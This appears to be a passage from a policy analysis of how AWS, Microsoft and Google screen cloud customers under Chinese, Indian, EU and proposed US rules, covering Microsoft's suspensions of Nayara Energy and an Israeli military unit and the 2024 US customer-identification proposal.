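Chinese law imposes a stricter identity check and also determines which company may perform it. A counterterrorism law in force since January 1, 2016 forbids internet businesses, among others, from serving customers who refuse to identify themselves. That month, Azure China's *Azure 重要提示* ("important notice") gave existing customers three business days to submit their details or face likely suspension. Customers who responded quickly received a 168-yuan voucher. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 made real-name registration a general duty of network operators.

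China also treats renting out cloud capacity as a telecommunications business that needs a license, and it has long kept that license from most foreign-owned companies. In 2024 it began letting foreigners fully own some data-center businesses in a few pilot areas, but AWS and Azure still operate through Chinese licensees. Azure's licensee is 21Vianet, which Microsoft says obtained a newly required cloud license in August 2017.

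AWS has two regions in mainland China. Beijing Sinnet Technology runs the one in Beijing, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology (NWCD) runs the one in Ningxia. Customers sign with these companies and pay in yuan. According to AWS China's *Amazon Web Services FAQs*, a login for the Chinese regions doesn't work in the rest of AWS, or vice versa. Sinnet describes Amazon's affiliates in its privacy policy as "Technical Providers."

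Only organizations registered in mainland China can open an account there. According to AWS China's *Frequently Asked Questions for Amazon Web Services China Region New Account Registration*, they must submit a business license or similar certificate and name an information security administrator who has a passport or one of a few other accepted identity documents. The administrator must have the authority to deal with illegal content, attacks and unlawful use of VPNs, and be able to talk to the regulator in Chinese. The Chinese regulator therefore has aKnown contact to telephone, in addition to the kind of record that CERT-In wants to consult after an incident. A customer who then launches a public website must file it with the authorities or, if the site is commercial, obtain a license.

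Azure follows the same pattern. Microsoft describes Azure in China as physically separate from its other services, and business customers sign their agreement with 21Vianet. Microsoft's *Azure in China checklist* gives eligibility as "any organization" for global Azure and "legal entity in China" for the Chinese service.

The operators have a practical role as well as a legal one. Fox Business' *Amazon Cloud Customers Are Told* reported that in 2017 Sinnet e-mailed its users to tell them to delete software for getting around China's internet filters. Sinnet cited requests from the ministries responsible for the police and for industry. Amazon said that Sinnet was responsible for its customers' compliance with local law, which makes it hard to count the rules in Beijing as AWS policy.

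Google Cloud has no region in mainland China; its nearest regions are in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that Google had abandoned a project called Isolated Region, which would have let an outside organization control a separate Google cloud in countries such as China. Google therefore has no Chinese screening policy to compare with those of the other two companies.

### One company in Frankfurt, Mumbai and Beijing

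Suppose the drug-discovery firm with the sanctioned majority owner has its main office in Frankfurt and subsidiaries in Mumbai and Beijing, and each of the three opens an AWS account for its local region.

| | Frankfurt | Mumbai | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | None in the ordinary sign-up | PAN card or certificate of incorporation | Business license; identity document of the security administrator |
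| Further questions | Contact details, card, telephone code | The same, plus purpose, ownership type and one senior manager | Details of the security administrator; telephone check |
| Contract with | Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL (Luxembourg) | Amazon Web Services India Private Limited | Beijing Sinnet Technology |
| Who may demand the customer's records | German and other EU authorities; US courts | CERT-In and other Indian authorities; US courts | Chinese police and regulators |

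The Frankfurt office finishes in minutes. If German prosecutors later want its details, an EU regulation that has applied since August 2026 lets them send an order across borders directly to AWS, even though the contract is with a Luxembourg company. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American courts can also order Amazon to produce data it controls anywhere in the world, including the Mumbai records if Amazon controls them. Sinnet holds the Beijing records, and Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

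None of the three sign-ups reveals the sanctioned owner. AWS India learns that the customer is a company and who one of its managers is. A Chinese business license names the company's legal representative but not its shareholders. India and China both make providers collect more documents than AWS asks for in Germany, but those documents help the authorities find someone after an incident. They don't help much with enforcing US sanctions, which depend on who profits from the customer.

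The Mumbai check also has a gap because it depends on the customer's address, not the servers' location. The Frankfurt office could use its German account to rent servers in Mumbai without submitting an Indian document, and the Mumbai subsidiary has to pass the Indian check even if it only uses servers in Frankfurt. Similarly, according to Google's *India Account Migration FAQ*, a customer with an Indian billing address pays in rupees whichever region it uses.

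The wording of CERT-In's directions does not limit the duty to customers with Indian addresses. In its FAQs, CERT-In answered a question about foreign firms that serve Indian customers by saying only that the directions apply to "any entity whatsoever" in matters of cyber incidents. AWS appears to have read the duty more narrowly, as covering only customers with Indian addresses. That reading is practical, but CERT-In would surely also want to identify a foreign attacker who rents a server in Mumbai.

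### What splitting the policy costs

In India, AWS adds a few screens to its usual sign-up process, along with a document check and a retention period. BSA warned in 2022 that validation would take "significant time, effort and investments." No company has published what it spent, but all three hyperscalers stayed in India, and AWS's Indian accounts have the same functions as its others. Several VPN companies removed their servers from India because they sell anonymity, and the rule would have ruined their product. A hyperscaler's ordinary customers lose little by showing a certificate of incorporation.

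The Chinese split has cost far more. AWS and Microsoft need separate systems and local operators, and customers who work on both sides of the border need two accounts. Some features are also missing. For example, Microsoft lists security and machine-learning tools for Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines, that don't work in Azure in China. Most of the expense comes from China's licensing and data rules. If China had required only a business license at sign-up, AWS could have handled it as it handles India.

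Bradford's condition that separate rules must be costly for companies is therefore poorly met in customer screening. A company can add a national check cheaply if it uses the customer's stated address to decide who has to pass it, but an applicant with a foreign address and a foreign card may avoid the check. Separate credentials, as in China, prevent this but are expensive. A government can therefore get records of its own residents at little cost, but if it wants to know who is using every machine on its territory, it has to require something closer to the Chinese arrangement.

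### Whether the checks spread

AWS has not made the Indian check its standard. Elsewhere it still requires only the card and the telephone code, and in 2026 it made sign-up easier. Each extra document requirement drives away some honest applicants, and in Europe, data protection law also forbids companies to collect more personal data than they need. A company that demanded Indian-style documents from every German customer would have to justify the demand without an Indian order to cite.

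China's real-name rule has also stayed within the country, with one partial exception. In February 2025 AWS began to accept cards from China UnionPay, the main Chinese card network, for its global service. Customers who choose this method must enter a Chinese address and verify their personal identity or business license, according to AWS's *You can now use your China UnionPay credit card* (2025). A Chinese customer can therefore open an account for AWS's regions abroad with the kind of document that Sinnet would ask for. AWS gave no legal reason for the check, which may have more to do with the card than with the Cybersecurity Law, since the announcement presents UnionPay as an alternative to international cards. Either way, the requirement applies to Chinese customers and does not change what AWS requires of customers elsewhere.

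Chinese companies haven't fully extended the real-name rule abroad either. Huawei Cloud's *Real-Name Authentication Overview* requires real-name checks to use its services in the Chinese mainland.

### European sovereign clouds

The three companies have also been promoting sovereign clouds in Europe, where no law requires separate customer screening. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Like the Chinese regions, it has its own accounts and credentials, and AWS has promised that EU residents will run it. But AWS kept its ordinary sign-up checks there, which suggests that the differences in India and China come from their laws rather than from how the systems are built.

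Microsoft has made similar changes to control over data. In 2025 it announced that staff living in Europe would approve and monitor remote access to its European systems, and it offers customers ways to hold their own encryption keys. These measures concern what Microsoft's employees or a foreign government could do with a customer's data, and don't change who can become a customer. The drug-discovery firm would be a harder case. Amazon still owns the Brandenburg service, and there is no publicly known example of it accepting a customer there whom it refuses elsewhere.

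Screening could change more in clouds that European companies run with American technology. Microsoft's services are offered in France by Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini, and to the German public sector by SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud. S3NS, which the defense company Thales controls, offers Google's technology in France. As in Beijing, the local company signs the contract and can set its own conditions. But these services are aimed mainly at public authorities, hospitals and operators of essential infrastructure, whose identity is seldom in doubt. They therefore provide little evidence of how a European operator would treat an unknown customer who signs up with a credit card.

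## Microsoft's suspensions of Nayara Energy and an Israeli military unit

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy, one of India's largest oil refiners, and cut it off from its e-mail because the European Union had imposed sanctions on it. India decides which documents cloud customers there must show, but it doesn't apply EU sanctions and had no part in the decision. Two months later Microsoft disabled some of the services it sold to an Israeli military intelligence unit. It acted under its own terms, without any sanctions or government order.

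Microsoft knew who both customers were. Nayara lost office services such as e-mail, not rented AI chips, so its case shows the reach of a large company's refusal to provide service but does not test identity checks on people who rent chips. The Israeli unit lost cloud storage and AI services, which are closer to rented computing power, but Microsoft objected to how the unit used them, not to who it was.

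### Nayara Energy

Nayara's refinery at Vadinar, in Gujarat, can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The company has about 8 percent of India's refining capacity and 7 percent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025) names Kesani Enterprises, a consortium that includes the Russian investment firm United Capital Partners, as the other large shareholder.

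Rosneft's stake is just too small to bring Nayara under the US Treasury's 50 percent test by itself. The EU listed Nayara by name on July 18, 2025, so it didn't need an ownership test. Anyone bound by EU law then had to stop supplying the company with funds or other assets. The EU's stated reason was that Nayara refined large amounts of Russian crude and so took part in a business that earns the Russian government much of its revenue. India's foreign ministry replied that India does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions, meaning those the UN Security Council has not backed.

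Within ten days Nayara's employees had lost Outlook and Teams. *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (The Week, 2025) quotes a statement in which Nayara said Microsoft was also denying it access to its own data, although it had paid for its licenses in full. Nayara had received no warning, according to the complaint described in *Delhi HC to hear Nayara's plea for service restoration from Microsoft* (Mishra, 2025).

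Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under a section of India's arbitration law that lets judges temporarily protect one side of a contract dispute. Nobody appeared for Microsoft at the first hearing, on July 28, according to the court's order in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025). The judge set a second hearing for July 30, and Microsoft restored the services just before it began.

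Nayara then announced that the court had disposed of the case in its favor, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). But in the Delhi High Court's *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr* (2025), the judge noted that the services were back and closed the case without ruling on whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off Nayara's e-mail. He left all the legal arguments open and allowed Nayara to file again if necessary. A week later he added that Nayara could raise any remaining grievances with Microsoft, which would have to address them.

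It is unclear whether EU law required Microsoft to act. The EU regulation applies to EU nationals, to companies incorporated in the EU, and to business done at least partly there. Microsoft and its Indian subsidiary are not EU companies, but Microsoft has a large Irish subsidiary and many European employees, and the regulation would bind any of them who helped to serve Nayara. Microsoft may have thought it safer to stop everything than to work out which parts of a worldwide service involved Europe. Nayara called the suspension "corporate overreach" based on Microsoft's own interpretation of the sanctions, in a statement quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). The complaint has some force, because Microsoft evidently accepted a different interpretation within days.

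### The case against SAP

The court did rule on the legal question in a dispute with another supplier. SAP, a German company, makes the software that Nayara uses for its accounts and much of its administration. On July 24, 2025, six days after the EU announced that it had listed Nayara, SAP's Indian subsidiary told the company by e-mail that its license had become inactive because of an "export issue," and in a second e-mail that EU sanctions prevented it from providing support. The subsidiary later explained that it had used public information to establish that its customer was the company on the EU's list. Cloud companies seldom disclose how they match customers to sanctions lists.

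Nayara lost updates, license keys and help from SAP's experts. According to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*, Nayara's lawyers said it could not adapt its accounts to a tax reform that took effect on September 22 and could not issue invoices by hand.

Nayara argued that EU sanctions were irrelevant because two Indian companies had signed a contract under Indian law for services in India. SAP India answered that it could not provide the support without its German parent. It added that since February 2025, EU companies have had to use their "best efforts" to keep subsidiaries abroad from undermining the sanctions. SAP's lawyer said that its officials could be jailed in Germany. The contract stated that SAP was not liable if export laws, including those of the EU and Germany, forced it to suspend support. On September 23, 2025, Justice Amit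 Bansal declined to order SAP to restore support immediately and gave it time to reply (*Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, 2025).

A year later, on September 21, 2026, a different judge, Justice Vikas Mahajan, reached the opposite result and ordered SAP India to resume all its support at once. According to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026), he found that the suspension appeared to breach the contract, which gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules. He ruled that SAP could not rely on what he called "unproven EU sanctions" to claim that performing the contract was impossible. He treated SAP India as separate from its parent and refused to delay the order by a few weeks. The order is provisional until the court decides the full case. In mid-November, *रूसी कंपनी से संबंध पर प्रतिबंध* (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Amar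 Ujala, reported on an order that the support must continue.

The judge gave weight to Nayara's importance during an oil crisis, which he linked to the American and Israeli war with Iran. Business Standard says the company supplies around 8 percent of India's energy needs. That is probably too high, because S&P Global's 8 percent refers to refining capacity, and India gets more of its energy from coal than from oil. A small firm with the same contract might not have received the same treatment.

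The ruling matters to cloud companies because they also sell through Indian subsidiaries under Indian law. AWS's contract requires customers to warrant that they are not on any EU sanctions list, so Nayara could not truthfully have accepted it after July 2025. But SAP's contract also mentioned EU law, and Justice Mahajan did not consider that enough. An Indian court could decide that Indian law overrides a clause in a worldwide contract.

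Such an order puts SAP in a difficult position, though perhaps less difficult than its lawyers suggested. EU rules require the parent company to make its best efforts, but it can argue that it had no effective way to stop a subsidiary from obeying an Indian judge. A national court can thus give a multinational company a legal reason to treat customers in one country differently.

### The Israeli military unit

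Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit was using Azure to store huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to *‘A million calls an hour’*, AURDIP's republication of the Guardian article, the unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customized area within Azure. The reporters' sources said the calls were stored in a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands.

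In May 2025, Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Azure or its AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review and said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

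On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the article, concerning the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). He said Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but would continue its work to protect Israel from cyberattacks. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products.

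Smith said that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's files. The reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing. Heim and colleagues had expected a similar limit in AI training, where a provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses but can't see the data. Long before August, Microsoft could have known how much storage the ministry was renting in the Netherlands, but it apparently needed the Guardian's reporting to learn why the ministry wanted so much.

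Smith described the ban on mass surveillance as a principle that Microsoft had applied in every country for more than two decades. The written rule may well be the same everywhere, but its enforcement in this case depended on journalists with inside sources, and few customers attract that much press attention.

Human rights groups thought Microsoft had not gone far enough. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) describes a letter in which the organization, Amnesty International and others asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. In December 2025 a coalition of lawyers and rights groups warned Microsoft that its past and continuing services could expose it to civil and criminal liability.

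### Notice, appeal and the home government

| | Nayara Energy | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | EU sanctions | Microsoft's own terms |
| Services lost | E-mail, Teams and other office services | Some cloud storage and AI services |
| Notice | None, according to Nayara | Seven weeks between the press report and the cut-off |
| Chance of appeal | An Indian court, under the contract | Talks with Microsoft; no known court case |
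| Home government | Rejected the sanctions; its court heard the case | Was itself the customer |
| What happened next | Microsoft restored the services within days | The unit reportedly planned to move its data to AWS |

Unit 8200, which Microsoft suspected of breaking its rules, had far more time to prepare for its suspension than Nayara, which had broken none of them. A sanctions listing can make a supplier liable from the first day, whereas a company that enforces its own terms can take as long as it likes. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to later Guardian reporting excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. There may have been little left in the storage by the time Microsoft disabled it.

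Nayara had no reliable way to appeal within Microsoft, so it went to court in Delhi, where it needed two days. It could also have challenged its listing before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, but such cases take far longer than a refinery can manage without e-mail. Microsoft has a subsidiary, employees and many customers in India, and it had good commercial reasons to avoid an Indian precedent limiting its right to suspend service. A customer in a country where Microsoft has less at stake would have less influence.

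Microsoft made both decisions without an order from the US government. The US government was more involved in a dispute earlier in 2025 over one man's email account.

### The International Criminal Court's e-mail

On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order that led to sanctions against Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister, Yoav Gallant. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many people in Europe concluded that the U.S. government could shut down a court on European soil through an American company.

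Microsoft disputes that account. In June Smith told journalists that the company's actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ..." as JusticeInfo reports. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with Khan's account being disconnected, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* cites an earlier report in which Microsoft said the court itself moved Khan's e-mail to Proton. Microsoft later apologized to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence on the matter and maintained that the court decided which users had access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

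Microsoft's denial and the Associated Press report could both be true. The denial concerns services to the court, which is Microsoft's customer, while the report concerns one user's account, so Khan could have lost his e-mail while the court kept its service. Even if the court's own staff disconnected him, they may have done so because Microsoft could not lawfully continue serving him. Nobody has published the correspondence that would settle this.

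If the sanctions were the reason, they affected a single person inside an organization that was not itself sanctioned. A check on the customer's name and owners would not have identified him. To apply such sanctions fully, a cloud company would have to screen its business customers' individual users or rely on those customers to do it.

### Whether a refusal should hold everywhere

The best argument for refusing a customer worldwide is that the EU cannot enforce its sanctions in Gujarat, where Nayara has its refinery. Most of Nayara's business is also out of the EU's reach, so freezing its assets in Europe would do it little harm. Sanctions hurt such a company when suppliers that need access to Europe stop dealing with it anywhere. In July 2025 Nayara had to reduce refinery output because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it was short of fuel storage, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's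 *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). If suppliers had followed the sanctions only inside the EU, they could have continued their normal business with Nayara.

Some evidence also supports the EU's concern about whom the refinery benefits. Free Press Journal's *Indian-Refined Fuel From Nayara Energy Reaches Russia Amid Ukraine-Linked Fuel Shortages* reports that traders shipped gasoline from Nayara to Russia in 2026, when Russia was short of fuel after Ukrainian attacks. India denied selling directly to Russia, and sales by traders don't prove that Nayara knew where the fuel would go.

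The argument is stronger for Unit 8200. The Palestinians whose calls it recorded had no contract with Microsoft, and those in Gaza and the West Bank could not vote for the government that was listening to them. Microsoft enforced a rule that no state was enforcing on their behalf. If its terms had barred only uses that the customer's own government considered illegal, they would have been useless against that government.

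The opposing argument is about who gets to decide. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote in his message about Israel. Indian voters can't vote out the EU's member governments or Microsoft's board, as they could an Indian government that adopted sanctions they disliked. India had considered and rejected the sanctions, but Microsoft put them into effect there for a few days anyway, against a company that supplies a noticeable share of the country's fuel. Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP* reported that Nayara made a similar objection in its separate case against SAP, calling SAP's suspension of support an extraterritorial application of law that left Indian companies at the mercy of foreign firms' interpretations.

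Khan's case makes this objection harder for Europeans to dismiss. A company willing to enforce one jurisdiction's sanctions list worldwide can help the EU act against a refiner, but it can also help Washington act against a prosecutor whom most European governments support. To promise to apply only justified sanctions, a company would have to judge the foreign policy of every country where it operates.

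Both sides could agree on a better procedure for suspensions. Many supporters of the sanctions would accept giving customers a warning and a chance to copy their data, as far as the law allows. That would have spared Nayara some of the harm, but it would also give a customer such as Unit 8200 time to move its data elsewhere.

The effect of either refusal is easy to overstate. Nayara cut production because of problems with shipping and storage, not because Microsoft suspended its services, and Microsoft then restored them. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the report is right, Microsoft's rule applied only to its own services, and the unit needed only one other large provider willing to host the recordings.

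### Moves to other providers

While Microsoft's services were down, Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for e-mail, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara could not replace SAP's software as quickly, because years of accounts and customized programs ran on it, and the company spent a year in court trying to get SAP's support back.

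European critics called for alternatives to American providers as soon as they heard about Khan's account, and Heise's *Microsoft's email block a wake-up call for digital sovereignty* reported some of these calls in May 2025. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. American companies were promoting sovereign clouds in Europe, which addressed some of the same worries. Microsoft had promised in April to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It is unclear whether that promise would help someone in Khan's position, because sanctions on one official are not an order to suspend services for the rest of his organization.

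In India, politicians and business leaders used the Nayara suspension to argue for domestic software. By October 2025 the central government had moved the e-mail accounts of about 1.2 million employees to Zoho, an Indian company. The government had awarded Zoho the contract in 2023, two years before Nayara lost its e-mail, so the contract was not a response to Microsoft's suspension.

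## The 2024 US customer-identification proposal and the cloud companies' response

In January 2024 the US government proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to ask foreign business customers who owns them. AWS, Microsoft and Google don't ask that in their ordinary sign-up, and they and their trade associations opposed much of the proposal. The rule has never taken effect. The companies sent the government written requests in 2021 and again in 2024, so readers can check which of them ended up in the text.

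### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting servers from US providers to attack American targets, then moving to new servers before investigators could obtain the records. Some rented through resellers abroad, who might not know their customers' names. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It listed the records providers should keep, including customers' national identification numbers, and let the department exempt providers that used good security practices to deter abuse.

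President Biden kept the order, and in September 2021 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) asked the public how to carry it out. It received 21 comments. Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, added AI as a second reason to identify cloud customers. It directed Commerce to make US providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and it extended identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, 2024, proposed rules to carry out both orders.

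When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the AI reports lost their legal basis and the duties on foreign resellers lost much of theirs. He left his own 2021 order in place at the time, so Commerce could still finish the customer-verification part. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024), and there is no sign that Commerce has completed it since. The AI chip rule that took effect in November 2026 is a separate measure.

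### What providers would have had to do

Each US provider would have written its own customer identification program, which had to meet minimum standards set by Commerce. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would collect a name, an address, payment details, an e-mail address, a telephone number and the locations from which the customer would use the service. It would also log the IP addresses the customer used to run the account. A corporate customer would have to name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it or exercised substantial control over it.

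AWS, Azure and Google Cloud already collect most of the contact and payment details, but asking about owners would have been new. The drug-discovery firm would have had to name its majority owner, and AWS would have had to verify that person's identity and could then have checked the name against the sanctions list. Customers would not have had to name owners below the 25 percent threshold unless those owners exercised substantial control.

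The proposal would have let providers verify identities with documents, other methods, or both, as long as they formed a reasonable belief that they knew who the customer was. Their written procedures would have had to say when they would refuse, restrict or close an account if they couldn't verify the customer's identity to that standard. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, compared with five years in India. American customers were exempt once the provider had established that they and their owners were American, so in practice a provider would have had to ask every customer.

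The proposal would have required foreign resellers to have a written program of the same kind and made the US provider responsible for their compliance. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a problem would have had 30 days to end the relationship. The intermediary in Shenzhen University's tender would have had to record who its customer was. The sale would have remained legal, but American investigators could have requested that record.

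Under the proposal, the provider would certify its program to Commerce every year, list its foreign resellers and report how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify. It would also have to explain how it would stop people who had failed verification from opening new accounts. Zach Edwards of Silent Push later asked for a similar measure after watching Funnull repeatedly return to Amazon.

The proposal also allowed Commerce to order US providers to refuse or restrict customers in a country where many people used American cloud services for cyberattacks or resold them to attackers. Orders could also target particular foreigners. An order would lapse after a year unless Commerce renewed it.

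Separately, a provider would have 15 days to report an AI training run that met the government's criteria if it knew, or had reason to believe, that a foreign customer was paying for it. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, and details of how the customer protected the finished model from theft. In one of Commerce's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The American company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model.

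Violations could bring civil penalties of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Anyone who willfully broke the rules could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Whether the rule would have applied abroad

Commerce decided not to count a US provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers, which would have limited the rule's reach. AWS contracts with the drug-discovery firm's offices through subsidiaries in Luxembourg and India, and those subsidiaries would not have had to run a customer identification program as US providers.

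AWS's foreign subsidiaries might have had to check their customers' identities as resellers. The proposal defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person with an account for supplying cloud services to others, and it counted any cloud product owned by an American company as a US product. If AWS's Luxembourg company sells capacity that belongs to its American parent, it could arguably meet that definition, and the parent would have had to require it to carry out the checks. The proposal is unclear on this point. If the subsidiaries did not count as resellers, most of AWS's European customers would have escaped the rule, and AWS would have had to choose between using one check worldwide and using a lighter one for customers who contract with its subsidiaries.

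### The exemption for deterring abuse

Commerce could exempt providers from most of these duties if they ran what it called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. A provider would watch for red flags, such as suspicious identity details, unusual account activity or a warning from the police, instead of identifying each foreign customer at the start. It would plan its responses in advance, from contacting the customer to closing the account, and a senior manager or the board would approve the program. Before granting an exemption, Commerce would consider how well the provider cooperated with investigators and whether it worked with other companies to develop ways to detect abuse. An exempt provider would still have to report AI training, and Commerce could withdraw the exemption at any time.

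The 2021 order introduced the idea of an exemption before any company had commented. Many of the 2021 commenters then asked Commerce to publish good practices that providers could follow instead of costly identity checks. In September 2023 the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), mostly executives from telecommunications and technology companies, recommended developing such practices before considering identity checks. Commerce put the exemption and the checks in the same proposal, with the checks as the default.

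Much of the proposal's wording is older than the cloud debate. US banks have had to form a "reasonable belief" about a customer's true identity since 2003, and a 2007 rule against identity theft required lenders to look for red flags, train staff and get their boards' approval. The proposal therefore didn't take these requirements from the cloud companies.

Funnull might have defeated both a deterrence program and identity checks. Amazon repeatedly closed the group's accounts, much as a deterrence program requires, but failed to keep it out. Buyers who had obtained accounts by fraud might also have deceived an identity check.

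### What the large companies asked for

The industry had already made its main arguments in 2021. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), a business lobby, objected to collecting national identification numbers because they were hard to verify online and criminals would supply false ones. It asked the government to rescind the order and promote better security instead. Microsoft and Google Cloud said that their existing measures against abuse served the government's aims, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*.

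Friedman reports that the second round drew nearly 500 comments (*BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). AWS told Commerce the rule would be ineffective and might drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure computers on their own premises, according to Friedman (2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft was more willing to accept some form of screening. It asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and limit collection to the most useful data, according to Friedman (2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

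The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, wanted deterrence programs to become the main method, but its *Comments to Commerce Rule for IaaS Providers* (2024) found serious faults in the exemption as drafted. Commerce had set itself no deadline for deciding on applications, and a company that lost its exemption would have no right to notice or appeal. CCIA predicted that many providers would therefore spend their money on identity checks, even though they thought deterrence worked better.

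CCIA also questioned the legal basis. The emergency-powers law behind the proposal covers dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, but providers would have had to question Americans as well to find out who was foreign. CCIA added that collecting so much personal data could conflict with the EU's privacy law. Commerce had already argued in its proposal that EU law either didn't protect this data or allowed exceptions for it.

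In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), eleven associations, including CCIA, asked Commerce to address AI reporting in a separate rule and limit it to countries of concern. They said providers lacked ready access to some of the information they would have to report, such as customers' training practices. Heim and colleagues had expected this lack of access. BSA, the software association that had opposed India's rule, also wanted the two orders handled separately. It asked Commerce to state clearly that ready-made software and development platforms were not IaaS.

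Most of these groups relied on NSTAC's conclusion that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse, so the industry was to some extent citing its own executives. The committee argued, reasonably, that criminals would buy stolen identities and the market for them would grow. But it also admitted that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the alternatives for telling foreign abusers from domestic ones. Neither side had good data on how many attackers an identity check would stop.

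Civil-liberties groups shared some of the industry's concerns for their own reasons. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) warned about the privacy risks of collecting data that malicious actors would target. CCIA, the companies' association, feared that other governments would copy the rule and use it to find dissidents and journalists. The exporters in Bradford's account want their standard copied abroad, whereas CCIA was warning against the spread of a US standard that its members had not yet had to meet.

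### Smaller providers and the fixed cost of compliance

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition represents web hosts, data centers and domain-name companies, most of them small or medium-sized. It signed the joint letter but went further in its own filing (2024), asking Commerce to withdraw the proposal. Microsoft's request to trim the data requirements would not have solved the problem for the coalition's members, which had no system for checking identities. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to build one.

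The Coalition was also less hopeful about the exemption. It thought that a deterrence program might cost more than the identity checks it replaced, and that the red flags relied on providers continuing to collect personal data. If Commerce insisted on a rule, the Coalition wanted the rule to specify which precautions would protect a provider from penalties. It said that otherwise large companies might eventually find ways to comply, but small ones would operate in constant legal uncertainty.

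Commerce expected much lower costs, totaling between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year for 25 to 1,837 companies, or an average of roughly $11,000 to $93,000 each. It assumed that identifying, verifying and recording a customer would take 20 minutes. The Coalition said that Commerce had allowed for only 100 to 1,000 new accounts per company each year, far too few for many internet services. At 20 minutes each, a provider with a million new foreign customers a year would need about 170 full-time employees, unless it automated most of the process.

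The Coalition's own comparison was also weak. It cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review and took at least a month. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. A bank's review of a corporate client is also far more thorough than a check on someone renting a small server.

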